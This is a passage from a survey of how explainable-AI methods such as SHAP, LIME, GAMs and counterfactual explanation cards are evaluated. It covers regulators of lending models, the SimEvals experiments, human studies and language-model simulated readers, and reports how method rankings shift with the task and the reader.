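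Regulators could also limit the bank's choices with a standard that fixed the method, its settings and the comparison group, so that every bank had to use the first column of the table. The bank would still choose the model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions, and the SHAP scores could differ considerably even where the predictions matched. Two models can reach the same answer by different routes, so this is not necessarily a fault in SHAP. Bordt and colleagues' result on breast tumours is more worrying, because the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels. A regulator who saw only the explanations might not notice that the second model had learned nothing useful.

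The paper's conclusion applies to explanations of single decisions, not to tools that examine a model's internals. Its experiments all use tabular data. The paper largely exempts models simple enough to read directly, though it says there was no known research on how those models fare when interests conflict.

Günther and colleagues, including two of the four people who wrote the paper, have since proposed a partial remedy. Providers would attach an "explanation card" to each explanation, stating the conditions under which it holds. In one example, a model refuses an applicant a loan for lack of savings, and the advice is to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice stays valid for any savings above that amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. A new job or another dependant might change the result.

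The card rests on a mathematical condition. Let *f* be the model's score, *t* the score needed for a loan, and *x*<sub>C</sub> the counterfactual. The counterfactual is stable if each input has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* around *x*<sub>C</sub> such that

*f*(*x*) ≥ *t* for every *x* between *l* and *u*.

A regulator who finds one refusal inside the card's limits has shown that the card is wrong. A counterfactual alone doesn't give the regulator such a definite statement to test. But the provider still decides which counterfactual goes on the card, so a bank could choose the one least embarrassing to it and still issue an accurate card. Günther and colleagues believe the cards could help companies comply with Articles 13 and 86, but they have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misreadings.

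### Claims that can turn out to be wrong

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard for interpretability in general. A claim about how a model works should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and small changes to the input do not overturn it. It should also be predictive, so that people can use it to predict what the model will do in situations they have not yet tested.

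The main example is a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form. Researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might represent either "doctor" or "male", and only "doctor" would suggest bias. Testing the model on sentences unlike the training data could settle the question. Without such tests, a regulator might penalise a company for a bias its model doesn't have, or clear a company whose model is biased.

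The paper rates four families of methods against the three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which use concepts labelled by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention, which shows the words a model gives weight to | No | No | No |
| Probing, which trains a classifier to detect a concept in activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

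None of the methods in the table meets all three criteria. The researchers rated the methods using their own judgement of the literature, without a scoring procedure. The table omits SHAP and counterfactuals, although a regulator is more likely to receive these than any of the methods it includes.

The standards are still useful to a regulator because they apply to a claim no matter who makes it. Suppose a bank claims that an applicant's sex has no effect on its decisions. The regulator draws 300 past applications at random, changes only the sex and reruns the model. One changed decision refutes the claim. If no decision changes, the regulator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all decisions would change, because a true rate of 1% would leave all 300 unchanged only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The bank's expert can repeat the test on another sample, and both sides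 can check the claim against next year's applicants. The test would miss a model that used occupation as a substitute for sex, so the regulator would need a separate claim about that.

Bordt and colleagues could reply that the regulator has just tested the model and never needed the bank's claim, and they would be right for a claim this simple. A claim about the mechanism behind the decisions would add more, because it would also cover kinds of applicants who are missing from the sample. But none of the four families can fully support such a claim yet, according to Lee and colleagues' own ratings.

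### A financial supervisor's approach

Bank supervisors can also limit the harm that a poorly understood model can do. In 2025 the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published *Managing explanations*, a paper on AI explainability by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues. It points out that many existing rules on model risk do not mention explainability but implicitly require it through their requirements for documentation, validation and independent review. Those requirements would be hard to meet with complex AI models.

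The paper suggests that supervisors may have to accept a model that is harder to explain if it performs better and the bank manages the risks properly. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, it suggests restricting them to certain kinds of risk or applying an output floor, a minimum that holds whatever the model calculates. A floor protects the supervisor's goal even when the explanation is poor, because capital is a single number and holding more of it is safer. Loan decisions have no equivalent safeguard, since approving everyone would not be safe either.

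### Would a public benchmark help?

Recital 74 also refers to EU law on measuring instruments, which suggests one good use for a public benchmark. Inspectors can test a shop's scales with known weights. Similarly, a regulator could test its own tools on a set of lending models, some with planted discrimination and some without, and keep the tools that detect the discrimination and rarely flag a model without it. Banks would have little opportunity to tune for this benchmark, because it would not test their own systems.

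A score that a bank submits for its explanation method would be much weaker evidence. The score would measure how the method performed on the benchmark's models, which might be quite different from the bank's. The bank could also try many methods and settings on the public tests and submit the best result, and the work of Bordt and colleagues suggests it would have many to choose from. Even an honest ranking would be of limited use to a regulator, who has to decide whether this bank's statements about this system are true.

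The regulator could instead publish the rules of the test and keep the cases secret, drawing new ones from each bank's own applications. This follows Bordt and colleagues' advice that the examiner should design and run the tests. The cases would stay secret only until the first appeal, when the bank would demand to see those used against it, so the regulator would need a fresh set for each inspection. Comparisons between banks would then depend partly on which cases happened to be drawn. A sample of 300 is enough to expose a common fault, but the regulator would need about 2,300 cases from each bank to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one where 1% of decisions change with the applicant's sex from one where 2% do.

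## One set of methods on three tasks: the SimEvals experiments

The benchmarks and studies described so far differ in readers, tasks, models and methods all at once. A more direct test of whether the task matters would keep the methods and change only the task. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind. Their approach, SimEvals (simulated evaluations), replaces the user of an explanation with a small trained model. They tried it on three tasks and repeated two of them with people.

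All the methods explain models that make predictions from tables of data. SHAP works as in the loan example. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, fits a linear formula to the model's outputs for them, and reports the formula's weights. A generalized additive model (GAM) makes the predictions itself by adding up a separate curve for each input, so anyone can see what each input contributed.

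### A trained stand-in for the user

Each simulated evaluation has three steps.

1. *Generate the information.* The researchers collect what a participant in a study would see, such as a person's census record and its SHAP scores. They pair it with the right answer to the question the participant would face.
2. *Train a stand-in.* A small neural network learns to predict the answer from that information. This corresponds to the practice round in a human study.
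3. *Measure accuracy.* The researchers test the network on new cases.

If the stand-in is much more accurate with LIME than with SHAP, LIME's output contains more useful information about the answer. Training a network is much cheaper than recruiting people, so researchers can screen many methods this way and run human studies only on the promising ones. Chen and colleagues do not treat the accuracy as a forecast of how well people would do, and they advise against reading much into small differences.

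### Predicting the model's output

In the simplest task, the user sees a record from the 1994 US census and says whether the model will predict an income above $50,000. Researchers call this forward simulation. The idea behind it is that someone who understands a model can predict what it will do.

The task follows a human study in Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Thirty-two students, each with at least one course in computer science or statistics, took 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers. In the forward test, a student studied 16 cases with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for new cases. The student then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. The model was wrong on half of the test cases, so students could not do well just by working out the true answer.

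In the forward test, students never saw an explanation of a case they had to predict. Hase and Bansal required this because many explanations reveal the answer. LIME's output, for instance, can include an estimate of the model's prediction.

SimEvals omits this safeguard. The stand-in is given the explanation of the very case it has to predict, so its 100% accuracy with LIME is not surprising. When Chen and colleagues gave it only LIME's weights, accuracy fell to 96.3%, below the 99.3% it reached with SHAP. Which method ranks higher on this task therefore depends on how much of LIME's output the user sees. SHAP's scores also give away the prediction, because they add up to the difference between it and the average prediction.

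Chen and colleagues compare these results with accuracies from Hase and Bansal's study, which were 82% with LIME, 76% with a rule-based method called Anchors and 71% with no explanation. But those figures combine forward simulation with another test, in which students saw an explained case and predicted the effect of editing it. When Hase and Bansal analysed forward simulation separately, across census records and film reviews together, none of the five methods they tried clearly helped.

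In their study, the ranking of two methods may also have reversed between tasks. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on census records but by only 1 on film reviews. Prototype explanations, which show the most similar example the model has learned, raised it by 2 points on census records and 4 on reviews. Each estimate is uncertain by nine or ten points either way, so chance could account for the change in order.

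### Judging what happens if a feature rises

In another task, the user predicts whether the model's output would go up if one input went up and the other inputs stayed the same. Someone refused a loan asks much the same question when they wonder whether a higher income would help.

This task comes from *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), which argues that the mathematics behind SHAP and related methods does not match what people want from an explanation. One consequence, which Chen and colleagues take up, is that a positive SHAP score does not mean that raising the input raises the output. In the loan example, income added 0.10 to the applicant's risk because she earned less than average. A reader could easily take the plus sign to mean that earning more would increase her risk, when it would reduce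 it.

With a curved relationship, the answer may be missing from the SHAP score altogether. Chen and colleagues used invented furniture whose price depended on its height and length. In a simplified version, suppose that for tables of a fixed height a model calculates

price = 30 − (*length* − 12)²

and that lengths are spread evenly between 7 and 17. The average price is about 21.7. A table of length 11 and a table of length 13 both cost 29, so SHAP gives length a score of about +7.3 in both cases. But making the first table slightly longer raises its price, while making the second slightly longer lowers it. LIME's weight is roughly the slope of the curve, about +2 for the first table and −2 for the second, so its sign answers the question. In the experiment, every item came from a different pricing model with its turning point in a different place, which kept users from learning where prices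 began to fall.

Chen and colleagues then gave the task to 80 crowd workers, 20 for each method and 20 with no explanation. Each worker practised on 15 items with feedback, then answered 15 more without it. Workers were right 69% of the time with LIME and 41% with SHAP, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

The wording of the instructions also affected how people read the scores. In a pilot, a fuller description of the scores led several people to assume that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more. That assumption works for LIME but not for SHAP. Chen and colleagues shortened the description so that participants would learn from the feedback instead.

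### Finding a fault in the training data

Debugging is a developer's task, and it often starts with the data. In their third task, taken from *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), Chen and colleagues ask the user to decide whether a model's training data contained a particular fault. The fault arises when some people's ages are missing from the census data and someone fills the gaps with the average age, 38. If most of the gaps belong to high earners, the model learns to associate being 38 with a high income.

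One case reveals little about a fault like this, so the crowd workers saw charts that plotted the scores of 1,000 people against each input. This study also had 80 participants, 20 for each method and 20 who saw only the model's predictions. The table shows the percentage of right answers in each task.

| Task | User | LIME | SHAP | GAM | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Stand-in | 100 | 99 | 99 | 89 |
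| Say what happens if a feature rises | Stand-in | 100 | 65 | 64 | 60 |
| Say what happens if a feature rises | People | 69 | 41 | 46 | 49 |
| Find the data fault | Stand-in | 76 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Find the data fault | People | 48 | 67 | 64 | 41 |

### Where the ranking reverses

LIME beats SHAP by 28 points when people judge the effect of raising a feature, but loses to SHAP by 19 points when they look for the data fault. If the methods were equally good, gaps this large would arise by chance with probabilities of about 0.002 and 0.04 respectively. LIME also beats GAM on the first task and loses to it on the second. The data-fault result would be fairly weak evidence on its own, but the stand-in shows the same reversal with much less uncertainty.

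The most likely reason is that the two scores measure different things. A SHAP score reflects how high the output is at a particular age, so the scores for people aged 38 stand out from those for people slightly younger or older. LIME fits one slope across a range of ages, which probably smooths the spike away. The user needs that slope to judge the effect of a rise in age.

The experiment does not completely isolate the task, because the data also changed from invented furniture to census records, and the display changed from one item's scores to charts of 1,000 people. The stand-in never looked at a chart, so the display cannot be the whole cause of the different results. GAM explains only itself, whereas SHAP and LIME explained a different model, so part of any difference between GAM and the other two may come from the models.

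A single ranking of SHAP and LIME would therefore mislead some users. Both studies recruited the same kind of participants, so the reversal does not depend on differences in expertise. Changing the task, or at least the task along with its usual data and display, can be enough to reverse the ranking. Applying this result to different audiences is an inference, since the crowd workers were neither developers nor loan applicants. But an applicant is more likely to ask how a higher income would affect the decision, and a developer is more likely to look for faults in the data.

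Even within debugging, the ranking of the methods depends on the fault. When the fault with missing ages affected 5% of high earners instead of 30%, the stand-in's accuracy with GAM fell from 100% to 59%, about the same as with LIME, while with SHAP it was still 81%. Chen and colleagues also tested a fault in which two columns held the same information. The stand-in's accuracy with SHAP ranged from 75% to nearly 100% as the fault grew stronger. With GAM it never averaged more than 84% and varied widely from run to run, and with LIME it stayed close to chance.

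Kumar and colleagues show how a repeated column affects some versions of SHAP. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one moves the prediction. Suppose age and education each move the prediction by 0.2 alone and by 0.3 together. Each moves it by 0.2 when it comes first and by 0.1 when it comes second, so each scores 0.15. If a second column repeats education, age comes first in only a third of the orders, so its score falls to about 0.13. The two education columns split the rest, about 0.08 each. Education now looks less important than age, though the model makes the same predictions.

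Kumar and colleagues give the example of a sensitive feature and a harmless-looking one that always matches it. Two fairness audits of the same model would report different scores depending on whether they counted both features. A developer who notices this discrepancy has found the fault, but it is a problem for anyone who relies on the scores.

### How data scientists used the tools

Chen and colleagues' participants knew they were looking for a fault and practised finding it. Developers rarely have either advantage. Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about problems in their work, then built those problems into the census data. They gave 11 other data scientists at a large technology company the data, a trained model, a tutorial and either SHAP or a GAM tool. They asked indirect questions, such as how age was related to income.

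Four of the 11 noticed something wrong with the ages. Three noticed that two columns both recorded education, and only one noticed that several labels for federal employees meant the same thing. On average they found 2.5 of the six problems, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem. The participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

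Some participants used the tools to explain problems away. One saw the spike at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another reasoned that a publicly available tool must be doing something right. Two others largely gave up on the tools because the charts were not clear enough.

Kaur and colleagues found similar results in a survey of 197 data scientists. They showed about half of them charts with labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw these charts were less confident in the model than the others but rated it about as ready for use. Fewer than 6% could say accurately what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

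GAM users also read their charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs. Crowd workers in the later study did about equally well with both, but they had a different task, so the results do not conflict.

A developer's benchmark that scores only whether an explanation contains the evidence would miss most of these failures. The spike at 38 was on the charts, but most participants had no reason to be suspicious of it.

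### Information that a person cannot use

Using SHAP scores, the stand-in network detected the missing ages in every test case, while people given the same scores were right 67% of the time. Much of the gap comes from how many numbers the network can combine. It detected the fault 63% of the time from one person's scores, 84% from ten people's, and nearly 100% from about a hundred people's. Nobody can take in that many lists of scores by reading them, so people depend on a chart, and a poor chart can hide information in the scores.

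The network also had up to 1,000 training examples, while each person had 15, but this explains only part of the gap. On the furniture task with LIME, the network was already right 93% of the time after four examples. The workers had to discover a rule while setting aside what they believed about furniture and about the word "importance", and not all of them managed it. In pilots, people struggled when an item had three or more measurements, so the final version had only two.

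A low score for the stand-in is therefore more informative than a high one, which shows only that the answer can be found in the explanation. If a trained network cannot find the answer, most people probably cannot either, unless they have knowledge of the subject that the network lacks.

It does not even show that the explanation is faithful. For example, the punctuation highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system would let a stand-in spot every error. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend checking faithfulness separately.

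### Simplified tasks and real decisions

Testing people instead of networks does not solve the problem if the task is artificial. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a simplified task with a real decision. Both used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. For the real decision, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and an explanation.

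One type of explanation showed four similar meals whose fat content the AI knew, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People who predicted the AI's answer preferred the similar meals (62%), while people who made their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists (63%). Trust differed between the two groups in the same way.

People were not more accurate with the type of explanation they preferred. In the simplified task, they were right 64% of the time with either type. In the real task, accuracy differed between the types only when the AI gave bad advice. People then reached the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% of the time with ingredient lists, the type they preferred and trusted more. A benchmark based on the simplified task would not have shown this difference.

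Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is that people have to study an explanation to predict what an AI will say, but can make a decision without reading it closely. A smaller study supports this. When 11 people talked through their reasoning while making the real decision, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the simplified task, probably because thinking aloud made them pay attention.

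Hase and Bansal also found no clear evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the model's behaviour correctly. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest link, but it does not support benchmarks that only ask people which explanation they like.

The SimEvals tasks are simplified in Buçinca and colleagues' sense. Deciding whether a known type of fault is present, after practice with feedback, differs from noticing an unexpected fault at work. The reversal between LIME and SHAP shows that simple tasks can rank methods differently, but neither task establishes which method a working developer should use.

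### Simulated readers in 2026

Language models have since replaced small trained networks as stand-ins for users. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared feature attributions put into words with models' explanations of their own answers. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, received a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another question on the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions from adding the explanation, across 1,204 pairs of questions.

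| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The sentence and its most influential words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| The model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| A fluent rewrite of the attribution | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

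The order is the same for all three models, so a ranking can be stable when the task and the reader stay fixed. It was less stable when Hong and Roth changed the test. They trained a smaller model, with and without explanations, to imitate each of the three and measured how much the explanations helped. Step-by-step reasoning still helped, but the results for attributions agreed weakly with the judge's or were the opposite.

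A whole sentence from the passage helped the judge, but isolated words did not. The size of the excerpt mattered more than how polished the writing was, so the most readable explanation may not be the most useful to a developer who wants to predict a model's answers.

Much of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come from what it reveals about the passage. In one case, the judge read in the reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and correctly predicted that the model would not give a founding date for the Eastern office. Any competent reader of the passage might have noticed this. When Hong and Roth gave the judge Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the other two models, the average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from help with the questions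 rather than from information about a particular model.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a related problem in tests where language models act as simulators, predicting how a classifier will label texts. The simulators often labelled the texts themselves and made little use of the explanations. Given only the task description and the label names, they matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the true label would have matched it only 50% of the time. It seems the simulators tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

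Poor explanations could therefore score as well as good ones. For one classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". On average, the simulator's predictions were equally accurate with either method.

One remedy is to replace the labels with neutral names such as "Class 1", so that the simulator has to learn from the explanations, but this can fail. Poché and colleagues showed this with an explanation that only reveals which real label each neutral name stands for. It contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every other concept-based method they tested. They recommend that every such benchmark include a deliberately empty explanation like this one, use more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and report results for several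 simulators. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may make better use of explanations.

The furniture task avoids this shortcut because every item has its own pricing rule, so general knowledge does not help. The shortcut is still available when debugging a language model, because the model's behaviour usually concerns things a capable reader already knows about. The prompt-editing test by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues is closer to debugging because the task is to find what caused a behaviour, but it does not show whether a human developer would get more out of white-box tools than the AI models did.

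## The same explanations shown to different readers

In the SimEvals experiments, the ranking of LIME and SHAP reversed when the task changed, even though the participants were the same kind of people. A ranking could also change with the reader. Several studies have compared how different groups respond to explanations, and most found differences. These differences rule out a single ranking only if the groups order the methods differently.

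### Lower scores or a different order

Suppose developers and loan applicants rate two methods from 1 to 7. The table gives the developers' ratings and two possible outcomes for the applicants.

| | Developers | Applicants, case 1 | Applicants, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Method B | 5 | 3 | 4 |

In case 1 the applicants give lower ratings than the developers, but both groups prefer A by one point, so a single ranking could serve both. In case 2 the developers prefer A and the applicants prefer B, which is a rank reversal. The applicants' average rating is 3.5 in both cases, two points below the developers', so the two cases would look the same in a study that reported only this difference.

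Each audience's ranking depends on the gap between the methods, meaning A's score minus B's. If the gap has the same sign for every audience, the ranking holds, even if the gap varies in size. If the applicants had given A a 4 and B a 3.8, the size of A's advantage would depend on the reader, which statisticians call an interaction, but A would still come first. A study shows a reversal only if A beats B in one audience and loses to it in another, both times by more than chance would explain. Both audiences therefore have to judge both methods on the same question.

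### What people want from an explanation

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investing experience. They asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how important 12 qualities of an explanation would be in different contexts. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as loan decisions or medical diagnosis, in up to six contexts. The crowd workers all considered an AI system that helps with personal investments. They first practised telling the 12 qualities apart, and skipped the context of improving a model because most had never done it.

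Faithfulness had the highest average rating in both groups, 4.30 among experts and 4.38 among crowd workers. But when the purpose was to find out what an AI system can and cannot do, it ranked fourth in the combined ratings, behind comprehensibility, communicating the AI's uncertainty, and being open about the explanation's own limits. The table shows how much three of the combined ratings varied by context.

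| Quality | Assessing what the AI can do | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |

Readers rated comprehensibility more than 0.7 points above completeness in the first two contexts and almost as far below it in the third. The same readers gave all these ratings, so their priorities reversed with the purpose.

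Experts and crowd workers did not differ significantly in how the context changed their priorities (*p* = 0.53), though with 67 people in total, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. The groups did differ in how they rated the qualities overall (*p* = 0.002). Across the five contexts that both groups rated, experts rated compactness slightly higher than personalization (3.45 to 3.23), while crowd workers rated personalization higher (about 3.9 to 2.98). The experts' gap is so small that it may be due to chance, so the apparent reversal may not be real. Liao and colleagues also warn that the two groups may have understood some of the qualities differently, for instance because experts have firmer ideas about what is technically feasible.

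These are opinions about explanations in general. Nobody in the survey compared two methods, and ranking methods would require scoring each one on each quality and combining the scores. The contexts are also incomplete, because Liao and colleagues concentrated on immediate uses of an explanation and left out contesting a model's decision. Their auditing context seems to cover both auditors and regulators, since one expert cited the need to check legal compliance as the reason for a high faithfulness rating.

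### When both groups are wrong

*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing this, because people with and without a background in AI saw the same three kinds of explanation. They watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and flowing lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots behaved identically but "thought out loud" in different ways. One gave reasons for its actions in plain language, another used plain language without reasons, and the third displayed only numbers.

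The numbers were Q-values, a robot's learned estimates of how good each available action is. They show which action the robot rates highest but not why. The participants did not know what the numbers were or which number belonged to which action.

Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, but for different reasons. People with a background in AI associated numbers with logical thinking. They judged this robot more intelligent even though they found it the hardest to understand, and many expected to be able to act on the numbers later. People without that background thought the robot was intelligent because they could not follow it.

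A benchmark that asked people how intelligent each robot seemed might therefore have produced similar results for both groups, and both would have been misled. A ranking can be stable across audiences and still be wrong. The two groups would also need different help. Someone trained in AI needs to know that Q-values cannot reveal the cause of a mistake, while someone without training might first need to know what the numbers are. Ehsan and Riedl suggest designs that make readers reflect, such as what-if questions. They use the experiment only to illustrate this problem and do not give each group's full ranking of the robots, so the order may have differed between the groups.

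### Age, personality and experience

If readers' backgrounds affect how they use explanations, designers might tailor explanations to individuals. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, tested whether this is worth pursuing. They recruited 149 people online to check the work of a classifier that flagged toxic comments. For each comment, LIME supplied the ten words that had most influenced the classifier. After working for up to 20 minutes, participants rated their trust in the system and how well they thought they understood it. They also answered 12 questions, worth 15 points in total, that tested their actual understanding.

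Nimmo and colleagues then looked at whether eight characteristics (age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits) were linked to these results or to how much people engaged with the task. Only age and openness to new ideas predicted actual understanding. A 60-year-old would score about two points lower than a 20-year-old with the same personality, and more open people also scored lower. Age and the five traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

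Eight characteristics and four outcomes make 32 comparisons, so one or two would look significant by chance. The result for age (*p* = 0.005) is strong enough to hold up despite this, but the one for openness (*p* = 0.026) may not be. Nimmo and colleagues also doubt the openness result, because their short personality questionnaire measures openness poorly.

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, which counts against tailoring explanations to personality or gender. Tailoring would also require people to fill in a questionnaire first, which is hardly worthwhile for a system they use once, as a rejected loan applicant might. They do not extend this conclusion to whole professions, and they call for more research on larger groups such as data scientists, subject experts, regulators and auditors, who may need different content. Their data cannot settle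 whether these groups do, because all participants rated their experience with AI between 1 and 6 on a scale that went up to 10, and most were near the bottom. Participants also saw only LIME, so the study could show that some readers score lower than others but not that they would rank methods differently.

How well people thought they understood the system was unrelated to how well they did (a correlation of 0.01), which matters for any benchmark that relies on ratings. Trust rose slightly with perceived understanding (0.20) but not with actual understanding (0.03).

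### Adding text to a chart

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from seven scenarios, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Everyone saw each chart both alone and with an explanation written by a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The study measured only perceived understanding and trust, so these results don't show whether people actually understood the model better.

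The size of the gain depended on how much experience readers had and what kind. People who rarely used explainability tools gained more understanding and trust from the text than frequent users did, whereas people who often used AI in everyday life gained more trust than those who rarely did. These frequent AI users may also have gained more understanding, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A benchmark that grouped readers only by "AI experience" would mix these two opposing effects.

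A chart alone and a chart with text can count as two methods. The benefit of adding text varied with the reader, but Truss and colleagues found a benefit at every level of experience with explainability tools, so the ranking of the two methods did not change. The average effect on understanding was also positive in all seven scenarios. The study cannot rank the charts, because each scenario used a different type of chart and a different problem.

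The text also included information that was not in the chart. For the circuit board, it cited an earlier study in which heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The language model was instructed to include such figures where they were available. These figures give readers a reason to trust the tool even if they don't understand the chart.

Almost all of the gain in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points) went along with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding, and recommend testing comprehension and whether people can detect errors. If perceived and actual understanding are as loosely related as they were for Nimmo and colleagues' participants, these ratings are weak evidence of which readers the text helped.

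### A language model in four roles

*XAI-Arena*, from September 2026, replaces the readers with a language model. GPT-5.4 rated explanations of models that make predictions from tables, while playing a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user without a technical background. It gave marks from 1 to 7 for eight qualities. The five methods were SHAP, LIME, the counterfactual method DiCE and two others:

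- Partial dependence plots show how a model's average prediction changes with one input.
- Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input and measures how much worse the model performs.

The study reports the persona's influence as omega squared (ω²), an estimate of the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from the role the model was playing. It is 0 if the role makes no difference and 1 if the role accounts for all the variation. It can also describe the influence of the explanation method.

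| Quality | Effect of persona (ω²) | Effect of method (ω²) | Highest-rated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 0.711 | 0.189 | Permutation importance |
| Overall interpretability | 0.630 | 0.135 | Permutation importance |
| Clarity | 0.596 | 0.109 | DiCE |
| Actionability | 0.467 | 0.323 | DiCE |
| Help in judging how far to trust the model | 0.304 | 0.519 | Permutation importance |
| Enough information for the task | 0.214 | 0.653 | SHAP |
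| Faithfulness | 0.071 | 0.869 | SHAP |
| Transparency | 0.037 | 0.814 | SHAP |

A rough check suggests that the published 0.711 for the persona's effect on simplicity is too high. On average, the simulated developer's simplicity ratings were 1.84 points above the end user's, the data scientist's 1.75 and the manager's 1.34. The variance of the four personas' averages is about 0.54, and the variance of all the simplicity ratings is about 0.90, so the persona's share is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.60. The same calculation for the effect of the method on faithfulness gives about 0.67 instead of 0.869. As in the table, the persona still matters most for simplicity and the method for faithfulness.

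### Does the order of the methods change?

Even a correct ω² for the persona would not answer this question, because it describes the average difference between readers. In the invented example at the start of this section, ω² would be the same for case 1 and case 2.

The simulated end user generally gave lower ratings, which is compatible with either case. *XAI-Arena* charts each method's average rating by persona, but it reports no statistical test of whether the methods' ranking differs between personas.

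The gaps between methods suggest where their order could reverse. SHAP's average faithfulness rating is 2.23 points above LIME's, and the persona hardly affects faithfulness ratings, so any persona is very unlikely to rate LIME above SHAP. On overall interpretability, permutation importance leads DiCE by only 0.31 points, while the simulated developer and end user differ by 1.51, so a small difference in what the personas prefer could reverse the order.

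The highest-rated method depends on the quality being rated. SHAP leads on faithfulness, DiCE on actionability and permutation importance on simplicity. Audiences that cared mainly about different qualities among these three would choose different methods, even if every persona gave identical ratings.

The consistency of the faithfulness ratings is also limited evidence that the explanations are faithful, because GPT-5.4 read them but could not test them on the model being explained. One technical check of faithfulness removes the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important and measures how far the model's output changes. The results of this check had a correlation of only −0.13 with GPT-5.4's ratings for SHAP and LIME. The ratings correlated more strongly with a method's stability, meaning how little its scores change when the input changes slightly (0.75 on one measure). But this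 may only reflect that SHAP is generally more stable than LIME and also got higher ratings.

### Checking the simulated readers against people

To validate the language model's ratings, the researchers asked 48 people recruited online to rate six explanations of two models' predictions about the same telephone customer. Four of the explanations were text only, two from SHAP and two from DiCE. The participants' average ratings of these four on eight qualities, 32 averages in all, had a correlation of 0.69 with the language model's ratings.

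Much of this agreement could come from the qualities being rated rather than from the explanations. If people and the language model both give higher marks for clarity than for transparency, the 32 pairs will correlate even if they disagree about which explanation is clearest. The correlations for single qualities avoid this problem, but each is based on only four points. They range from 1.00 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability, where the language model tended to give higher marks to the explanations that people found less useful for deciding what to do.

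The result for actionability is worrying, but the evidence is weak. A correlation of −0.894 among four items arises when one side's averages form two tied pairs and the other side ranks those pairs in the opposite order. Random ratings with such ties would produce this result one time in six, so it does not show that language models misjudge actionability in general. Still, no human ratings so far support the high rating for DiCE on actionability, which is one of the qualities an applicant is most likely to care about.

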